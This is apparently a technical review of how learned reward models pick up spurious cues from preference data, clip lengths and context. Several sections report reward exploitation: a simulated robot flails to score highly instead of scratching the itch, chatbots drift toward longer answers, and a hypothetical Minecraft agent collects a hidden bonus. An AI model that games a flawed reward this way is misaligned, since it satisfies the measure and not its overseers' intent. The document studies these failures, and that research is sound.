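$$\frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over test pairs}}$$

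In the dishwashing pool, a reward for plates and a reward for water agree on every training pair, so the numerator of connectivity is zero. Connectivity itself is then zero if the test pairs separate plates from water. In best-of-N data, the gaps between rewards grow in proportion to N, while connectivity can shrink exponentially. The best and worst of 16 answers probably differ in accuracy, length, structure and tone all at once, so the comparison is easy to judge, but many explanations fit the preference.

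In simulations with artificial data, a larger N worked better when there were few comparisons and a smaller one when there were many. With 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real text, a larger N helped when there were few labels, but a smaller N never did better. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required 32,768 generated responses instead of 16,384.

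On a safety test, adding low-scoring responses to the pool improved the reward model, while adding high-scoring ones made it much worse. Adding high-scoring responses also made it worse on school mathematics. McKinney and colleagues had found a similar problem with their running robot. In the tests on general chat prompts, another reward model supplied both the training labels and the test answers, so if that model favoured long responses, the test would count that bias as correct.

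### Keeping only the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep only the difficult pairs from a labelled set. They compare a chatbot trained on preferences with its version from before that training, and give a response a higher score if the training made it more probable. They rank pairs by the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and keep the lowest 10 percent.

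The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard test covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Data set | Source of labels | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | Automated | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Automated | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | Automated | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

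The selected pairs always beat a random sample of the same size, but the full set did better on all three automated data sets. On Skywork, selection raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 68.9 to 77.9 percent but lowered it on reasoning from 83.5 to 61.4 percent.

The ranking starts from the lowest difference, not the one closest to zero, so the pairs on which the selecting chatbot's preference contradicts the label come first. If that chatbot favours long answers, in many of these pairs a short answer will have deservedly won, like the three dishwashing pairs in a hundred that expose the cue. But they could equally be labelling mistakes. Qi and colleagues say that length alone doesn't explain their results, but RewardBench scores can't be used to tell which cues the selected pairs removed.

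### When the chatbot leaves the pool behind

Optimisation moves a chatbot away from the responses its reward model was trained on, just as it moved the Reacher arm to unfamiliar speeds. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, set a limit on the damage. If $L$ is the reward model's average squared error on the training distribution, its average error on the chatbot's current responses is at most

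$$C\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[w^2]}$$

where $w$ is how many times more often a prompt and response now occur together than they did in the training data.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error, $\sqrt{L}$, is 0.05. Suppose also that answers crowded with bullet points made up 1 percent of the training data but make up half of what the chatbot writes now. For those answers $w = 50$, and for the rest it is about 0.5, so $C$ is about 5 and the average error can reach 0.25. This worst case is realistic if the errors are concentrated in the rare answers. For example, a reward model that overrates those answers by 0.5 and is right about everything else has a typical error of only 0.05 on the training data, but it overrates the chatbot's current output by 0.25 on average.

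Tang and colleagues also split $C$ into a part for changes in the prompts and a part for changes in the responses. Training usually includes a penalty for differing from the original chatbot, which limits the second part but doesn't help if users start asking different questions. Keeping the chatbot close to the original may also prevent it from learning much, so the penalty only limits how far it can exploit a cue.

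The error $L$ is measured against the true reward, which preference labels don't reveal. If raters favour length for its own sake, $L$ is large even on familiar responses, but accuracy on held-out comparisons may still be high.

### Rewards for phrases

A language model's response can be cut into smaller units, just as a robot's trajectory can be cut into clips. *SP3O* cut responses into sentences. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter pieces, each meant to be a complete phrase. Its program starts a new piece wherever the next token is hard for a language model to predict, meaning that the entropy of the model's prediction is above a fixed threshold. In a familiar phrase such as "the Four Noble Truths", the later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so the phrase tends to stay in one piece.

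Raters still judge whole responses. The reward model scores each piece and averages the scores, and the fitting procedure adjusts them so that the averages match people's or programs' choices in a mixed collection of preference data. A chatbot then trains on the scores of the pieces. The researchers compared this with other units, using a small chatbot called Phi3-mini:

| Unit that receives a reward | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
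|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Phrase | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |

Rewarding smaller units of text was not better in itself. Sentence-level rewards produced the longest responses, and their advantage over whole-response rewards disappeared after adjusting for length. Rewards are hard to assign to single tokens because tokens are often fragments of words.

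When the researchers used a reward model trained on whole responses to score phrases, the adjusted win rate fell to 14.4 percent and responses shrank to 691 characters. Taranovic and colleagues had warned of the same mismatch with robot segments.

Averaging also brings back the added-constant problem, because a constant added to every phrase's reward raises both averages equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The chatbot trains on the sum of the phrase rewards, so a larger constant rewards it more for writing extra phrases. Yin and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the typical reward for each position in a response. Without that adjustment, the win rate fell from 31.1 to 19.6 percent and responses grew to 2,446 characters. Summing rewards during training can therefore create a preference for length even if neither the raters nor the pool is biased toward long answers.

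### Conversations and long agent runs

Clip length is again a choice when a language model holds a long conversation or carries out a task over many steps. *DynSess* (2026) deals with chatbots that play a character. Comparing single replies can't show whether the character stays consistent over time, so the method uses a language model to judge between stretches of several turns that follow the same earlier conversation.

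*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off for agents that act in an environment, similar to the one for robot clips. With whole runs, it is unclear which part caused the failure. Estimates of a single step's value are noisy, and some steps have value only in combination. For example, to fetch an apple from a fridge, an agent has to walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple.

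The method trains on comparisons of whole runs, single steps and groups of actions. The groups were formed in four ways: a fixed number of groups per run, a fixed number of steps per group, a cut wherever the agent was uncertain what to do next, and a cut wherever a language model judged that a subtask had ended. The first two are simple but may split a subtask. Agents trained with all three kinds of comparison outperformed those trained with earlier methods on three sets of tasks.

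For each group of actions by an expert, a reference model produces an alternative of the same length from the same starting point. The shared start removes the starting-state problem, and the equal length keeps the number of steps from serving as a cue. To account for what follows each group, a program has the reference model finish the task several times from the group's end and averages the results. This supplies the end value that partial return leaves out, although it measures what the reference model would achieve rather than what the best possible agent would.

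Matching segment lengths has a drawback in conversation. *SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social dialogue on selected segments, also requires both sides of a pair to have the same number of turns. According to its limitations section, the losing segment may therefore include harmless turns or leave out some of the mistakes. When harmless turns are included, training discourages them along with the bad ones.

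None of these methods relies on people to compare the segments, and all train the language model directly, without a separate reward model. In the pairs used by Gao and colleagues, the expert produced every winning group and the reference model every losing one, so any habit of wording that distinguishes the two will predict the winner at every segment length. Drawing both sides of each pair from the same model would remove this particular cue. Wu and colleagues suspected a similar problem with their video generator.

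## Whether the bias is worse in open-ended tasks where preferences depend on context

A preference is context-dependent when the same feature is good in one situation and bad or irrelevant in another. For example, a student may want three paragraphs on a question that a driver wants answered in five words. A chatbot's reward function therefore can't leave out the level of detail, whereas a good reward function for dishwashing can leave out how much water is running, because more water doesn't make a plate any cleaner.

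Many context-dependent preferences arise in open-ended tasks, which have no fixed test of success. A program can check whether a gripper is holding a cup, but not whether a story is moving or a new house suits its village.

### Detail in 70 percent of contexts

Suppose raters compare chatbot answers that differ only in how detailed they are. They prefer the detailed answer in 70 percent of the training contexts and the brief one in the other 30 percent. If the reward model's input leaves out the context, the model can give detail only one weight, $w$. It then predicts that raters choose the detailed answer with probability logistic($w$), and the loss is lowest when this equals 0.7:

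$$w = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The reward model always scores the detailed answer higher, so it predicts 70 percent of held-out choices correctly. If 70 percent of contexts in deployment call for brevity instead, it predicts only 30 percent correctly. A chatbot trained on this reward will give everyone detailed answers, including drivers.

Every label in this example is correct. The held-out test gives some warning, but the 70 percent result could easily be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between raters. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates as low as about 65 percent between people comparing the same responses.

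Adding the context to the input is not enough by itself. Write $d$ for detail, and let $c$ be 1 where people want detail and −1 where they want brevity. In a weighted sum $a\,d + b\,c$, the context term cancels, because both answers in a pair have the same context. The reward model has to multiply the two:

$$\hat r = a\,d + k\,c\,d, \qquad \Delta\hat r = (a + k\,c)\,\Delta d$$

If the pool contains only contexts where people want detail, the labels determine only the sum $a+k$, so a reward function that favours detail everywhere fits them as well as one that favours detail only where people want it. The example of the plates and the water has the same problem, except that here the missing pairs are those from other contexts.

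Open-ended tasks make this harder because they have so many contexts. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether the reader is an expert or in a hurry, combine into 1,024 contexts, so 1,000 comparisons cannot cover them all. The reward model can still do well if each fact changes the preference in a simple way independent of the others, since it then has to learn only ten effects, but it will do badly if the facts matter only in particular combinations.

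### The robot that had to scratch an itch

Tien and colleagues encountered such a combination in a simulated task where a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The robot's tool has to touch the itchy spot far enough from its previous point of contact, without pressing too hard. Moving the tool is therefore useful only on the itch.

As in the other tasks, a program labelled whole trajectories. The reward model correctly predicted 92.8 percent of held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.0 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. The robot trained on the learned reward turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to stay close to the itch. This flailing scored 16.6 under the learned reward, compared with 10.3 for the policy that scratched the itch.

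Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 86.9 to 92.8 percent, but success rose only from 0 to 1.3 percent. Larger networks and the removal of irrelevant features didn't solve the problem either. Performance improved sharply when the researchers gave the reward model an additional input, "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion.

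Tien and colleagues suspect that cues present throughout a trajectory keep the reward model from learning causes that matter only in some contexts. A reward for a certain joint movement depends on one variable and applies at every step, while the true rule depends on several variables, each of which counts only when the others have the right values. In support, they found that the learned reward responded to each feature nearly the same way throughout a trajectory, whereas a correct reward would respond differently once the tool was on the itch.

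This remains a suspicion. The "scratched" input also spared the network a difficult calculation, so the improvement could mean only that the rule was hard to learn, with or without a competing cue. The robot also confused a signed distance with an absolute one, as the Feeding robot did, and that mistake has little to do with context.

The remedy is also unavailable for open-ended tasks, where it would help most. A programmer could write the extra input for scratching because scratching has an exact definition, but nobody can write one for how moving a story is.

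### When the order of events matters

Sometimes the context lies in the past. A visitor who knocks and then opens the door is polite, and one who opens the door and then knocks is not. If the observation looks the same at both moments, a reward summed over single steps gives both clips the same total:

$$\hat r(\text{knock}) + \hat r(\text{open}) = \hat r(\text{open}) + \hat r(\text{knock})$$

The reward model must then predict 50 percent however often raters choose the polite visitor. More comparisons can't change this.

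One solution is to put the relevant history into the observation. Tien and colleagues did this for the itch task by including the tool's previous position and force in the input. A sum over steps could therefore have expressed the right reward, but the reward model failed to learn it.

Another solution is a reward model that reads the whole segment, so that the reward at step $t$ depends on everything up to that point:

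$$\hat r_t = f(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t)$$

A recurrent network does this by carrying a summary forward from step to step. A transformer compares each step directly with other steps and can give some of them more weight. If opening the door earns 1 point after a knock and −1 otherwise, and knocking earns nothing, the polite clip totals 1 and the rude one −1, so the predicted probability that raters prefer the polite clip rises from 50 to about 88 percent.

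Such a model can use only the history contained in the clip. If the visitor knocked before the clip began, neither the rater nor the reward model can take the knock into account. Clip length therefore limits which kinds of history the model can learn about from the labels. Reading the whole clip also exposes the model to more cues it could learn to rely on, such as how late in the clip something happens.

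### Building in Minecraft

The BASALT competitions tested learning from human feedback on open-ended tasks in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build with blocks. According to the proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers designed the tasks without reward functions. Teams received a short description in English and recordings of people playing. Human judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better.

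*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2022 task descriptions, in which the right behaviour depends on context. In one task, the agent has to find a cave and press the Escape key once inside. Pressing Escape is right only in a cave, and the agent can do it only once in up to 3,600 steps. In another, the agent has to build "a beautiful waterfall" and then move to a spot with a scenic view of it.

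A third task is to pen at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house without harming the village. Luring cows with wheat is fine, but taking them from a villager's pen counts as harm. The agent has five minutes, or 6,000 steps. A 1.5-second clip, the length Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, would cover 30 of them, or 0.5 percent. If the clip shows two cows in a new pen, a rater can't tell whether the agent lured or stole them.

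*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a competing team that trained a reward model on clips. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time in all four tasks, but the agent's behaviour did not visibly improve. The team left the reward model out of its final entry and came third with an agent that imitated the recordings.

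The labels explain much of this apparent reward misidentification. The team had run short of time and labelled clips with a program that preferred human play to the agent's, the agent's play to random actions, and later clips to earlier ones. The program used the same rule for finding caves and building houses, so a reward model could match its labels by recognising human-looking movement and signs that time had passed, without learning anything about caves or houses. The retrospective suggests that real human feedback would probably have helped.

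In 2022, the team KAIROS combined imitation with human preferences between videos of its agent. Its average score was −0.36, slightly below the −0.32 of the organisers' agent, which only imitated the recordings. Two expert human players scored 2.17 and 2.43. The winning team scored 0.73, using hand-written scripts for the parts of each task that people could describe exactly and machine learning for the rest.

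These scores are weak evidence about the effect of context. KAIROS changed several parts of the training at once, and the organisers limited each team to ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing for all four tasks. The agents differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted, so even a perfect reward function might not have produced a good house. Judges called a draw in 28 to 44 percent of comparisons, most often for the pens and houses. Milani and colleagues attributed the draws to agents that were hard to tell apart.

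### The same answers to different prompts

Language models allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can keep the answers fixed and change only the context. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 questions, then write a separate prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

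A reward model that ignores the prompt would pick the same answer for all four prompts and be right for one of them, or 25 percent. It would get 50 percent of the pairwise comparisons right. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.3 percent of the time and got 70.0 percent of the pairwise comparisons right. The leading models clearly use the prompt, but they still miss the most suitable answer about half the time.

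Rewording the prompts also affected the results. Zhou and Li tested three wordings of each prompt with the same meaning. The reward model with the best pairwise score ranked the four answers identically for all three only 58 percent of the time. This measure is strict, since a swap between two poor answers counts as a failure. The scores may also differ from those on real requests, because language models produced both the prompts and the answers.

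Pitis and colleagues built a similar dataset in which a change of context reverses the preference. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the better answer covers nutritional facts and history in one context, and the effect on the food industry in the other. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts, answers and labels, and people agreed with at least 95 percent of the labels in a small check. The table shows how often a reward model built on the language model Mistral matched the labels.

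| Form of the context | Context withheld | Context given | Context given, after training on reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating what matters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| A description of the situation | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench, a separate data set | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |

The ordinary reward model used the context most when a sentence stated what to look for. It did worse when it had to infer this from a situation, which is closer to what a chatbot or robot has to do.

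The model could also fail to follow a clear instruction. In one test by Pitis and colleagues, the prompt said that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On ordinary chatbot comparisons, the model's ratings still matched users' original preferences 64.8 percent of the time, when they should have mostly gone the other way. Training on reversals reduced this only to 51.8 percent.

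They separate two sources of error in such cases. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the reward model's estimate of it. If the model guesses the context as $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Suppose a detailed answer is 1 point worse than a brief one for the driver, and the reward model would estimate the difference as −0.8 if its input included who was asking. Without that information, it scores the answers as if for a student and estimates +0.9. Of the total error of 1.9, 0.2 comes from inaccurate scoring for the driver and 1.7 comes from scoring for the wrong person. Better labels for the same pairs would do little to reduce the 1.7.

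An experiment with five invented users resembles the 70/30 example. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same comparisons as each user would. Without information about the user, the reward model trained on reversals matched one user's preferences 78.0 percent of the time and another's only 31.3 percent, because its default assumptions suited the first user but conflicted with the second's preferences.

### What comparisons within one prompt leave open

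A reward can be split into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. If detail adds 1 to the reward in 70 percent of contexts and subtracts 1 in the other 30 percent, the prompt-free part is the average, 0.4. The prompt-dependent part is +0.6 where people want detail and −1.4 where they want brevity. A reward model that learns only the prompt-free part will favour detail in every context.

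Several methods try to separate the part of the reward that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a program that tries to recover the prompt from the response. A sentence about mortgage rates narrows down the question, whereas a cheerful opening would fit almost any question. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier method by Liu and colleagues that alters the training data to distinguish signals tied to the context from features unrelated to it. Removing the prompt-free part altogether would be a mistake, because some qualities, such as truthfulness, are good in nearly every context.

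The reward model may also add a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt. Comparisons within that prompt can't determine this constant because it cancels out, but it affects comparisons across prompts, for example when someone keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of a large collection of answers as training data.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with annotators' ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained some reward models to match each prompt's average rating and others only to match differences within a prompt. In the larger of two model sizes, training on the averages lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1 to 75.3 percent, but the answers the model selected across prompts were rated 0.118 points higher on average. Comparing the models only on accuracy within prompts would therefore have favoured the one that was worse at selecting answers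 across prompts.

Comparing answers to the same prompt can't reveal a number added to the reward of every answer to that prompt. This does little harm when the reward only has to rank those answers, because a chatbot can't choose its prompt. The problem may be worse for an agent that moves around. Suppose raters compare clips of house-building in Minecraft, and each pair takes place entirely in the desert or entirely on the plains. A bonus for every step spent in the desert would cancel out of every comparison, but an agent able to walk there could collect it. Clips long enough to cross from one landscape to the other could reveal the bonus. Pairs from different landscapes could also reveal it, if raters were able to judge them fairly.

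### Creative writing with the errors removed

Human judgements are available for creative writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 trained annotators score stories, poems, speeches and other texts by 20 language models. They first removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, then kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

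Four ordinary reward models, which output a single score, chose the better text 52.7 percent of the time on average, barely above chance. On RewardBench, where the worse answers often contain objective errors, reward models reach about 95 percent accuracy. Ying and colleagues conclude that training on preferences mainly teaches models to detect errors. In most preference data the better answer probably has fewer errors and better style, so a reward model that learned mostly from the errors would have little basis for choosing between texts without them.

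But they didn't train reward models on different pools, so the models may have seen too little good writing to learn what annotators valued. The average also hides differences between models. One ordinary model reached 62.6 percent on 1,200 English pairs, well above chance. Two others have identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error, though leaving one out moves the average only to 53.5 percent.

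Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging did better. One reached 81.8 percent in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50.3 and 62.6 percent. Length may have helped the best one, because the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the pairs were supposed to match in length. This difference also makes the ordinary models' results more surprising, since a simple bias towards long answers should have raised their scores.

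Preferences can also depend on genre, so a single standard applied to every genre should work in some and fail in others. One ordinary model agreed with the annotators on 78.3 percent of English scripts but 44.8 percent of English role-playing texts. These percentages correspond to 18 of 23 pairs and 13 of 29, so chance could explain much of the gap, especially since these were the best and worst of eight genres.

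### How clip length and sampling could make it worse

The claim that short clips or a narrow pool do more damage in open-ended tasks is an inference from separate results. It has four steps:

1. A reward model can learn a cue that accompanies the cause throughout the pool, as happened with Tien and colleagues' simulated robots.
2. The sampling scheme determines which contexts enter the pool, and clip length determines how much of each context a rater sees. This follows from the procedure, and the stolen cows illustrate it, but the competitions did not measure its effect.
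3. Reward models make too little use of context even when they receive it. The evidence comes from written answers, mostly with labels from language models.
4. Training on such a reward carries the cue into contexts where it does harm. The 70/30 calculation shows how, and the itch-scratching robot may be an example.

The evidence from robots and text is hard to combine because the robot experiments on clip length used tasks with one fixed goal, while the text experiments on neglected context used complete answers. A reward model might neglect context equally at every clip length. Open-ended tasks would then be harder, but the choice of clips would contribute no more to the bias than it does in other tasks.

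*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because it varies which pairs get labels and then tests the reward models on 1,000 prompts that were not in their training data. For each prompt, each reward model picks the best of eight responses. But the prompts come from the same collection of chatbot conversations as the training data, so the mix of contexts stays about the same. Two other reward models score the chosen responses, and their scores may also depend too little on the prompt.

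### Whether broader data and stronger models would be enough

There is a good case that the problem needs no special treatment of clips. Pitis and colleagues trained their reward model to use context better with about 34,000 examples, many of them reversals, and part of the gain carried over to a data set they had not built. In the notation of the 70/30 example, reversals are the pairs with $c = -1$ that ordinary data lack.

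A stronger language model may also need fewer such pairs. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses reward models that add a scoring layer to a language model. How well they handle unseen prompts and answers depends largely on how the language model already represents text. If it represents a hurried driver and a curious student differently before reward training, the reward model may need only a few comparisons to learn what each prefers.

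The results on size are less encouraging. In Zhou and Li's test, a model with 235 billion parameters scored only 3 points higher on pairs than the best small model that judges by generating text, which had 7 billion. It scored no higher than a specialised reward model with 8 billion. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. But a new base model can also introduce a new cue, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built on.

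A larger model or more data cannot supply context that is missing from the input. If the driver and the student type the same question, even the best possible reward model can only favour the more common of the two unless it has further evidence about who is asking. In the experiment with invented users, GPT-4 Turbo used past choices to infer a profile of the user whom the default assumptions had served worst. With two of these choices, the reward model's agreement rose from 31.3 to 55.5 percent. With 32, it reached 76.4 percent, close to the 81.5 percent it achieved with the true profile.
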